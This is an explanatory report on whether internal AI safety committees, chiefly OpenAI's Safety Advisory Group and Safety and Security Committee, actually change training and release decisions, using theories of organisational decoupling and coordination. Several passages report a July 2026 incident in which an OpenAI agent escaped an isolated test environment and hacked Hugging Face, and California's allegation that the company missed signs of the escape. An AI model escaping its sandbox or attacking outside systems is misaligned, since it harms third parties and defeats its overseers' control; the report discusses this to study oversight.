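# Do internal safety committees at AI developers change decisions?

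## What are internal safety committees, and how could one tell whether they work?

An internal safety committee is a standing group inside an organisation, with members from several of its units or from its board, that advises or decides on AI safety. It may be called a council, ethics board, advisory group or review committee. The best-known examples are at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides.

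The case for a safety committee is that it gives some people the specific job of asking, before a launch, whether it is safe. The executives who decide on the launch also answer for revenue and for keeping pace with rivals, and they depend on their staff for most of what they know about an unreleased model. A press release can show that a committee exists, but it is much harder to show that the committee changed what a company trained, released or delayed, and most of the available evidence comes from the companies themselves.

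### Four kinds of committee

Some companies have an advisory ethics board, often made up of outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes one at Axon, a maker of tasers and other police equipment. That board had eleven members and held two official meetings a year.

An internal safety committee can be a group of staff from different teams that reviews launches. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as a team of internal safety leaders that makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

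A board safety committee ranks above management. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When it became an independent oversight committee in 2024, its members were a professor of machine learning, a technology founder, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

The government counterpart is an interagency body, where departments with different missions are supposed to agree on a common position. President Biden created one, the White House Artificial Intelligence Council, by executive order in October 2023 to coordinate federal agencies' work on AI.

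### The path of a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough for a reader to follow a model from its first tests to its launch. It is the company's own description of what should happen, and other developers divide the work differently.

Staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. For each test, they have already set a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented new route to such harm. The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. Who does this work is disputed. Constantin (2026),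 in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

The SAG can first act at this point. Its members can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model or an outside evaluator running a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other launch conditions.

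The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk, and need not wait for the SAG. The board's SSC can then review the decision and require reports from management, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG also makes some less visible decisions. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) that the tests are based on. In ambiguous cases, it decides whether the framework covers a model. These decisions may matter more than the review of any one launch, since a model that the framework doesn't cover does not go through that review.

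Release is also a late point at which to intervene. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This happened during testing, so a careful decision about release would have come too late to prevent it. The 2025 framework allows an earlier checkpoint where forecasts justify one, and it requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but most of the review it describes comes shortly before deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research,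 internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. A committee could act at each of these stages if the company gives it a role there.

### What counts as a changed decision

A committee has changed a decision if the decision would have been different, in content or timing, without the committee. Testing this means comparing the actual decision with the one that would have been made otherwise, which nobody can observe.

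The case of Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how hard it is to tell whether a committee changed a decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that the model had Critical capabilities. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and decided to limit advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers at first. These changes were substantial, but the September announcement mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. The test results alone might have alarmed any executive. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI says prompted a two-week pause in some training, was only weeks old. The company's own framework also already required stronger safeguards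 for a Critical model. An outsider with only the two announcements cannot tell whether the SAG's advice was decisive or the SAG endorsed what the executives had already decided.

A committee can also have a negative effect. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board, which would be a particular problem if the board can only perform quick checks. The right comparison is therefore with what engineers and executives would have done without a committee, since they might have assessed risks more thoroughly.

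One can estimate what a company would have done without its committee by comparing a launch plan before and after the committee saw it, launches that went to review with launches that did not, or the company's conduct before and after it created the committee. None of these comparisons fully isolates the committee's effect. Riskier launches are more likely to go to review, and companies tend to create committees when much else is changing too.

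### A ladder of evidence

Short of the counterfactual itself, the evidence comes in grades. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. **The committee meets.** A list of members and a calendar establish this much. Neither has any bearing on whether anyone listens.

2. **The committee learns of a decision before executives take it.** Axon's board did not, on one occasion that mattered: as Schuett and colleagues recount, the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. OpenAI undertakes to brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The value of such a briefing depends on its date, because a committee that hears of a launch when the launch is already fixed can do little except object.

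3. **Someone records the advice.** In its framework OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, informed by the SAG's recommendations. With such records an auditor could compare advice with outcome. The public mostly cannot, since OpenAI's publication commitments cover test results and its reasons for a deployment, and do not extend to the SAG's advice as such.

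4. **Plans change after the advice.** To show this, one needs a dated plan from before the review and another from after it. What companies publish is likely to be a selection. When OpenAI set up the SSC in 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, it promised a public update on the recommendations it adopted. An outsider would learn from this what the board accepted, and nothing of what it turned down.

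5. **Plans change against the wishes of the executives in charge.** This is the strongest evidence, because it removes the main rival explanation, that the executives would have done the same thing anyway. It is also the hardest to obtain, since one has to know what the executives wanted.

A committee can influence decisions without ever providing the strongest kind of evidence that it does. If its members persuade a chief executive to postpone a launch, they have changed a decision, but from outside it looks like agreement. Conversely, a record of advice that executives rejected is good evidence both that the committee did its work and that its work was not enough.

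### Why a count of vetoes misleads

Counting vetoes can miss a committee's influence because of the anticipatory effect, in which people alter or drop a proposal before review because they expect the committee to object. OpenAI's procedure has a similar feature. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, staff are to start work on the safeguards before anyone has made a formal finding. A team that does so brings the SAG a launch with the protections already in place, so the SAG has no reason to block it.

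A simple calculation shows that the number of vetoes can be a very misleading measure. Let *N* be the number of proposals a committee receives, *b* the share that deserve a veto, and *p* the chance that the committee stops a proposal that deserves one. The expected number of vetoes is *N* × *b* × *p*. But *b* depends on *p*, because teams fix their proposals when they expect to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in 100 proposals would deserve a veto without review, and that this share falls linearly to zero as *p* rises to 1, so that *b* = 0.3 × (1 − *p*).

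| | Lax committee (*p* = 0.1) | Strict committee (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals per 100 submitted | 27 | 3 |
| Vetoes | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Bad proposals that go through | 24.3 | 0.3 |

The two committees have the same veto record, but one lets through about eighty times as many bad proposals as the other. In this toy model, vetoes are most frequent when a committee is moderately reliable and teams think it is worth trying to get proposals past it.

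Teams may change their plans because they expect a committee to object, but that possibility alone does not entitle a company to claim credit for a clean record. Defenders of any idle committee could claim this anticipatory effect, so it needs its own evidence, such as early drafts, withdrawn proposals, the dates on which safeguard work began, and testimony from people who changed a plan because they expected an objection. Even then, the teams may have had another motive, such as fear of an accident or of a regulator. Teams that expect a review may also improve their report more than they improve the model.

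### Three functions and two readings

So far the test has been whether a committee changes decisions. A committee may also exist to share information or to signal to outsiders that somebody is in charge of safety, and it can do all three at once.

OpenAI's committees illustrate each function. The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest authority to decide, since it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The Safety Advisory Group was first meant to inform. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI presented the group as a way to bring together expertise from across the company and prepare the leadership and the board for safety decisions. Informing them can be valuable even if the committee never opposes anyone, because an executive who sees a test result in time may act on it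 unprompted.

The SSC's timing raises the suspicion that OpenAI created it as a signal. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* notes that the company formed it after breaking up its "superalignment" team and after Jan Leike, a senior safety executive, resigned and criticised underinvestment in safety. When the SSC became independent some months later, Quartz said the change was probably an attempt to restore confidence after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Both observations concern motive, and a committee created to reassure people may still gain real influence.

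Employees may also believe that the committees have the role they claim. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the SAG and a third council. They wrote that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it matters for the committees' informational function whichever side is right, because a committee learns little from staff who believe that speaking openly is dangerous.

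There are two competing but reasonable views of these committees. In the favourable view, they influence decisions mostly early and quietly. They make staff write down the evidence, they put that evidence before the people who decide, and they make unsafe proposals embarrassing to submit. Public vetoes should then be rare, and the Astra delay, with no visible quarrel about it, is roughly what one would expect.

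On the sceptical reading, the committees are largely ceremonial adoption, meaning that companies set them up because outsiders expect them, have little intention or ability to use them, and leave a lasting gap between the formal structure and daily practice. The leadership that the SAG advises appoints its members and can decide without them. All of OpenAI's committees were in place when its agents attacked Hugging Face. California sued the company over that attack in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight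 of its experiments and then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations, and they count against the committees only indirectly because they concern how OpenAI ran its experiments. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Under both readings, committees would meet, publish their procedures and seldom say no. The readings differ on what the drafts, the dated advice and the recollections of the people involved would show, and nearly all of that evidence is inside the companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, seems to accept that internal assurances are not enough. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asks the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable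 behavior and results". Some outside access is now coming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with OpenAI's internal models, data and staff, with public reports to follow. The assignments ITPro lists concern the models, their training and their monitoring, and none of the four firms is assigned to find out how the SAG or the SSC reached a decision.

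## Why would an organisation set up a coordinating body that does not coordinate?

The sceptical view is that companies create safety committees because outsiders expect them. This applies an idea from the 1970s, when sociologists began to argue that organisations of all kinds set up departments, plans and committees partly to look properly run. Political scientists have separately studied government committees whose members met regularly but kept defending their own ministries' positions. Very little of this work concerns technology companies, but it is useful because it offers several explanations for an ineffective committee, each with different predictions.

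### Formal structure as myth and ceremony

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that coordination cannot fully explain why organisations have departments, rules and official procedures. The standard theory, which goes back to Max Weber, was that this formal structure exists because it coordinates complicated work, and that well-coordinated organisations outcompete the rest. But researchers who looked closely at organisations often found that staff broke the rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything.

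Meyer and Rowan's own explanation is that, over time, a society comes to regard certain structures as the proper way to reach a goal. People expect a company that takes accidents seriously to have a safety department, for example, and one that takes hiring seriously to have a personnel department. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs "myths" because people take the usefulness of the structure for granted without waiting for evidence that it works, not because the beliefs are false.

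An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, which helps it attract money and staff and protects it from blame, whether or not the structure does its job. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Another is a team of economists. Even if nobody reads or believes their analyses, managers whose plan fails can use them to show investors that they followed a prudent procedure.

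The structure then interferes with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. The organisation could refuse to adopt the structure, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the structure is for show, or promise to reform, but each option has drawbacks. For example, it would lose the legitimacy it wanted by admitting that the structure is for show, and promising reform would imply that its present arrangements are defective.

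Meyer and Rowan think such organisations usually choose decoupling instead: they keep the formal structure and let daily work go on separately. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect them closely. They set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. In one of the article's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. People inside the organisation assume their colleagues are acting competently and in good faith, and outsiders mostly accept this. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often take credentials at face value because this is more stable than constant inspection.

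The theory applies best where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils. A safety committee is more like the school, since a launch that goes well may have been safe even without the committee.

Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They argue that employees who believe in the structure often work informally to make things run smoothly, and that the confidence this creates is not fraudulent. They base their argument on other people's research and present no new data. Their article contains six propositions and some ideas for tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

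### Why organisations copy one another

If organisations adopt structures to satisfy outsiders, those that face the same outsiders should come to resemble each other. In DiMaggio and Powell's (1983) explanation, each organisation makes a reasonable effort to deal with uncertainty and constraint, and together these efforts lead to similar structures.

They described three mechanisms, which the spread of strategic planning among charities illustrates. Under coercive pressure, a charity writes a plan because a foundation or a government contract requires one. Under mimetic pressure, a charity that is unsure how to run itself copies one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as managers who attended similar training programmes or hire the same consultants bring the same ideas about good management to different employers.

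The number of organisations with a given committee is therefore weak evidence of whether such committees work or fail. Meyer and Rowan note that a particularly effective practice can spread and become a myth, so some structures that organisations copy without evidence will be good.

The reason for adoption seems to affect what happens next. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites research by Weber and others on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found that decoupling was more likely where coercion had driven adoption. This suggests that a committee required by a regulator might be more likely to exist only on paper than one a company chose to set up, although stock exchanges are very different from committees.

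A gap between policy and practice does not prove an intent to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Among companies under identical pressures, practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes arose without intent.

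### Policies that people follow but that do not work

So far, decoupling has meant that an organisation has a policy and does not follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this is no longer the most common or most consequential form. Outsiders now demand more transparency and accountability, so organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say. Decoupling then shifts to a means-ends form, in which people carry out the policy but it does not produce the intended result.

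Bromley and Powell expect that where the link between means and ends is unclear, organisations will keep adding internal structure to monitor and evaluate their activities, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. Auditing is an example. According to Bromley and colleagues, the accounting scholar Michael Power saw a sign of decoupling in the audit committees and audit officers that organisations create to deal with audits. The audits take place, but specialised units handle them, with only a loose connection to the organisation's purpose.

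Bromley and colleagues looked for both forms of decoupling among charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drew a random sample from 7,106 organisations and interviewed the leaders of 200. Of these, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first, but what leaders called strategic plans varied widely. Some charities lacked the will or the skills to use their plans. Others planned routinely, but it was doubtful whether planning served their main purpose. A count of plans would not distinguish either group from the charities that planning helped.

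It may be hard to close both gaps at once. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that compliance with voluntary sustainability standards can make their goals harder to achieve when outsiders find practices, causes and performance hard to understand. A detailed checklist, for instance, makes it easy to verify that a farm or factory complies, but it also discourages people from doing something more effective that isn't on the list. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) called on researchers to examine how companies' social responsibility activities affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

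An auditor could therefore confirm that every model went through the safety committee's review, that the reports were complete and that the right people signed them, even if the reviews tested for the wrong dangers.

### Negative and positive coordination

Even a committee that was not set up for appearances can disappoint if its members only check each other's drafts. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this negative coordination. The unit with main responsibility writes a draft, and the others check whether it harms their interests. In positive coordination, all the units concerned draft together and negotiate a joint solution. Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert (2016), in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*, describe negative coordination as the standard procedure in government and stress that the two modes are ends of a continuum.

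Suppose a city's transport department wants to rebuild a street and the parks department has a say. The invented numbers below show how much each department would gain or lose from three plans, compared with leaving the street alone.

| Plan | Transport | Parks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the road and cut down trees | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Resurface the road and keep the trees | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Move through traffic elsewhere and plant a park | −1 | +6 | +5 |

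Under negative coordination, Transport drafts the wider road, which it likes best. Parks objects, so Transport falls back on resurfacing, which harms neither department. They never discuss the park, even though it has the highest total, because Transport has no reason to propose it and Parks is only commenting on Transport's draft. If they drafted together, Parks could offer Transport something worth 4 points in return for the park, such as money for the new traffic route. Transport would get +3 and Parks +2, leaving both better off than with the resurfaced road.

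Positive coordination, however, takes more time and staff than negative coordination and causes more conflict, and the effort grows quickly with the number of participants. If three departments have four options each, there are 64 combinations to consider, and with ten departments there are more than a million. It can therefore be sensible for a busy government to settle for negative coordination, which at least prevents one department from harming another.

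### What happened in government committees

Norway's Afghanistan Forum worked better as a display of coordination than as a way to coordinate. The foreign, defence and justice ministries were all involved in Norway's engagement in Afghanistan. In 2006 the government created the forum for state secretaries, the politicians who rank just below ministers, to coordinate that engagement.

Interviews with politicians and civil servants, together with records from the ministries' archives, suggest that the forum's declared purpose mattered less than showcasing coordination and keeping the governing coalition together. Norwegian traditions for handling coordination problems and influential international reforms also contributed to the forum's creation, as the theory of copying predicts. Coordination improved mostly because the ministries shared more information. The forum succeeded as symbolic politics,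 which may explain why governments continue to create such bodies even when they do so little to achieve their declared purpose.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Many of the interviews took place about a decade after the forum began, when participants may have remembered their motives differently, although archived records from the time provide a check. No independent observer seems to have watched the forum at work. In early 2011 a researcher asked to observe a meeting, but officials declined, saying her presence could affect the deliberations. Meyer and Rowan would expect a ceremonial body to avoid inspection, but a committee with difficult matters to discuss would also have reason to refuse.

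Radtke and colleagues compared three working groups of German federal ministries, all dealing with problems that no ministry could handle alone. They analysed policy documents and conducted 24 interviews, mostly with ministry officials, in 2014 and 2015.

| Working group | Who led it | How members handled conflict | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation | Environment ministry | Each ministry protected its own area | Negative |
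| Raw materials | Economics ministry | Each ministry protected its own area | Negative |
| Immigration | Interior and foreign ministries together | All members negotiated in sub-groups | Positive |

In the climate group, the environment ministry prepared the agendas and drafts, and the other members saw representing their own ministries as their main task. The resulting plan contained no joint projects, and each activity had a single lead ministry. In the raw materials group, the other ministries did not intervene in the content of the economics ministry's drafts. One interviewee explained that "we wouldn't make progress working like that". Industry associations also sat in this group, but their presence did not change how the group worked.

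The interior and foreign ministries jointly led the immigration group. They and the development ministry formed a steering group, and each of the five sub-groups was led by one of these three ministries. Members said everyone in the sub-groups had an equal right to contribute ideas.

The study gives only limited support for the idea that shared leadership produces positive coordination. Radtke and colleagues treat shared leadership as one of their two signs of positive coordination, so the two are partly linked by definition. The other sign, how members negotiate, is more informative, and it agreed with the first in all three groups. But the immigration group also differed in that the government had set it up at state-secretary level, and its sub-groups had only started to meet in spring 2015 and had not yet had to agree on a strategy. All but one of the interviewees were confident that they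 could overcome their differences, but that is weak evidence about whether they did.

Structure may also matter less than what members think they are there to do. *Institutional logics in inter-departmental coordination* (2017) compared two German committees whose members came from different departments. In one, a "policy logic" prevailed, roughly meaning that members treated the matter as a problem to solve, and they agreed on a joint output. In the other, a "political logic" dominated and members could not agree. With only two cases, it is hard to be sure that the logic caused the outcome, because members who see that a deal is out of reach may well start to behave more politically.

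The broadest evidence comes from COCOPS, an EU-funded research project on public-sector reforms. *The Governance of Social Cohesion* (Lægreid, Randma-Liiv and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 4,780 senior officials in ten countries. Asked about their own policy area over the previous five years, 35% said policy coherence and coordination had improved, 31% said they had deteriorated, and 33% saw no significant change. Officials were least satisfied with coordination between national bodies from different policy areas, which 49% rated as poor and 28% as good. When their organisation's responsibilities clashed with another's, about two-thirds typically referred the issue to their superiors.

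During this period, 69% of the officials who responded considered collaboration between public organisations an important reform trend in their area. So governments put a lot of effort into coordination, but about as many officials thought it had got worse as thought it had got better. However, coordination might have declined further without the reforms. Only 24% of the officials surveyed responded, and only 11% did in the United Kingdom.

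The project also collected 22 case studies of new coordination practices, which included committees but also job centres, shared computer systems and other arrangements. Most had at least some positive effect on their main goal, but only three had rather strong effects. The researchers who wrote the case studies also judged at which stage the effects appeared:

| Effect on | Clearly positive | Somewhat positive |
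|---|---|---|
| Inputs and processes | 8 cases | 6 cases |
| Outputs and activities | 2 cases | 11 cases |
| Outcomes | 1 case | 5 cases |

Clear effects become rarer as one moves from procedures to results. Means-ends decoupling would produce this pattern, but more ordinary explanations could also account for it. Outcomes are harder to measure and take longer to appear, and many of the practices were new. Lægreid and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are not representative and that most of the information is expert judgement. One case is the German climate adaptation group that Radtke and colleagues studied, so it should not count as separate confirmation of their findings.

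Together, the studies suggest that coordinating bodies can improve information sharing more easily than anything else. The Norwegian ministries shared more information, and the German working groups helped ministries understand each other's positions, even where the groups wrote no joint policy. Lægreid and colleagues suggest that bodies struggle to go further partly because many lack authority, resources and powerful instruments.

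### Structures that start as a show and become real

Even if OpenAI created the SSC partly to reassure outsiders, the committee could still gain influence, just as a committee created with sincere intentions may never have any.

Sociologists use the term "recoupling" when a structure that people had kept separate from their work begins to govern it. In 2010 Tim Hallett described this at an American elementary school. The teachers had long had a lot of autonomy in their classrooms, while accountability was mainly an official ideal. When a new principal started to enforce it, the result was turmoil, as teachers lost routines they had relied on and resisted her.

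In 2010, András Tilcsik described a more gradual version of this in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted new budgeting procedures largely for appearances, and officials kept allocating money the old way. But it also hired people who believed in the new procedures, and as they gained influence, the agency began using the procedures to set its budget.

These cases show that recoupling can happen, but not how often, because researchers who study it choose places where it occurred. They suggest looking for someone who is willing to insist on the formal rules and has enough power to do so, since in both cases the rules became important when such a person arrived. An official promise helps that person, who only has to ask the organisation to do what it already says it does. This is one reason even a ceremonial committee might be worth having, though it can also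 reduce the pressure to create something better.

### What each theory predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to see inside an organisation if each explanation were right, and what would count against it.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee coordinates as intended | Members hear of plans early, and plans change after their advice | Plans look the same before and after review |
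| Ceremonial adoption with decoupling | Vague goals, little data on results, resistance to inspection, and decisions that ignore the committee | Leaders invite outsiders to check the committee's influence and act on what they find |
| Copying | Similar committees appear soon after a new law, a scandal or a prominent example | Committees differ according to each organisation's own risks |
| Means-ends decoupling | Staff follow the procedure, and the paperwork grows, but harm does not fall | Staff skip the reviews, or the reviews measurably reduce harm |
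| Negative coordination | One team drafts, and the others remove whatever affects them | The committee produces plans that no single team would have proposed |
| Recoupling | A committee with little influence gains more after a change of staff or leadership, often with conflict | Its influence stays the same however committed its members are |

Some of these explanations can be true at once. A company might copy a committee from a rival, and the committee might then practise negative coordination effectively.

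## What may the committees decide, and who can enforce it?

The safety committees whose rules are public can mostly only advise. Executives decide what to train and release, and they are usually allowed to go against the advice. OpenAI's SSC has more power than most, but it seems to share its authority to delay a release with the rest of the board. Outsiders can hold a company to some of its promises about governance, but the company largely decides how much to promise.

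### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so the group's advice can depend on one person. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a decision.

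These rules date from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the SAG's powers may change.

Anthropic gives more authority to a single executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote duties that include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and overseeing whether the company devotes enough resources to its safety policy. They could not tell whether the officer makes these decisions or checks other people's. If the officer makes them, someone else needs to check them. Anthropic had no standing committee for that, but it promised to send summaries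 of its test results to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that elects some of the directors. The trust could respond to a reckless launch by choosing different directors, but probably too late to stop it.

Stelling and colleagues read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, which may have changed the officer's duties.

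The table compares six companies. The entries for every company except OpenAI are based mainly on 2025 descriptions or grades of the companies' arrangements by Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

| Company | Who reviews or oversees risk | Formal role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG: staff whom the leadership appoints | Sees reports on capabilities and safeguards before deployment, and advises. The chief executive can overrule it. |
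| OpenAI | SSC: directors of the nonprofit parent | Receives briefings on major releases and reviews decisions. The full board can reverse a decision. |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer: one executive | Approves relevant training and deployment decisions |
| Anthropic | Board and LTBT | Receive summaries of test results. The trust elects some directors. |
| Google DeepMind | A committee that advises management, and some oversight from outside the board | Advice and oversight, with no board committee on risk |
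| Microsoft | Senior executives whom the company designates | Manage the risks that the company assigns to them |
| Meta | A leadership team | Largely undefined, though Meta sets out criteria for launch decisions |
| xAI | People responsible for particular risks, with no committee | Vague rules on launch decisions |

Among the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had a dedicated management committee for AI risk. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The other 11 relied on informal arrangements or on managers with other duties.

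Some councils have no formal role in decisions. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). Such a group may give useful advice, but its name suggests more authority than this description does.

### Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a release?

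OpenAI, the press and the SSC's chair have described the committee's power in different words. The main sources are OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the 2025 framework, O'Brien's Associated Press article *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), and OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk.

| Who and when | Words about the committee's power |
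|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Has, "along with the full board", "the authority to delay a release" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Can review decisions", while the board "may reverse a decision" |
| O'Brien, November 2025 | Has "the authority to halt" releases that it finds unsafe |
| Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, quoted by O'Brien | Can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" |
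| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and "overseen by" the SSC |

These descriptions are easier to reconcile if we treat the committee and the board separately. The committee's members are directors, so if they want to delay a launch and the chief executive refuses, they can take the matter to the full board, which can reverse the decision. On this reading, the committee alone could request a delay, as Kolter put it, but would need enough support from other directors to impose one.

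Some people read the committee's power more broadly. In October 2025, OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to restructure. LAist reports that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, understood the agreements to give the committee the right to control safety procedures and halt releases. Kolter said they largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If both are right, the committee could stop a launch on its own even before the agreements, and OpenAI's framework understates its power.

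The narrower reading fits OpenAI's statements better, since both the 2024 announcement and the 2025 framework give the full board a role. But the agreements came later, and OpenAI made them with officials who could have objected to its restructuring, so they should carry more weight where they conflict with the framework. The two readings would differ in practice only if the committee and the rest of the board disagreed. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release.

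The restructuring also left OpenAI with two boards. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board. Under the California agreement, Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, but he is not a member. The nonprofit could remove the corporation's directors if they ignored the SSC, since it has the exclusive authority to appoint and remove them, according to State AG Report.

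Overlap between the two boards may weaken the nonprofit's threat to remove the corporation's directors. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, did not sit on the corporation's board. The other directors can sit on both boards, so in a dispute about safety, some of them might have to decide whether to remove themselves from the corporation's board.

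The committee's role in making the rules may also have shrunk. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department oversees updates, and the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight". Oversight may let the committee comment on a change but not refuse it, as a power of approval would. But the two promises concern different documents, so the committee may still approve other rules. For European purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees the risks that the 2026 framework covers, and the SSC has no stated role beyond seeing the material changes.

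### Which design choices give a committee authority?

Schuett and colleagues group the choices in designing an ethics board under responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They reason from examples rather than measuring effects, and they warn that the right choices depend heavily on context. One can judge how much each choice adds to a committee's authority by imagining that executives want to launch a model, the committee objects, and neither side gives way.

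Legal structure probably matters most when a committee and the company disagree. A company can sign a contract with an external board and agree to follow its decisions. The board can't force the company to comply, but the company becomes liable if it breaks the contract. A committee of employees has no such protection, and senior management can disband it. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, the only ethics board with binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

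The SAG is a committee of employees, so OpenAI could not easily make its decisions legally binding. The SSC is harder to classify because its members get their authority from their seats on the nonprofit's board and are neither ordinary staff nor outside contractors.

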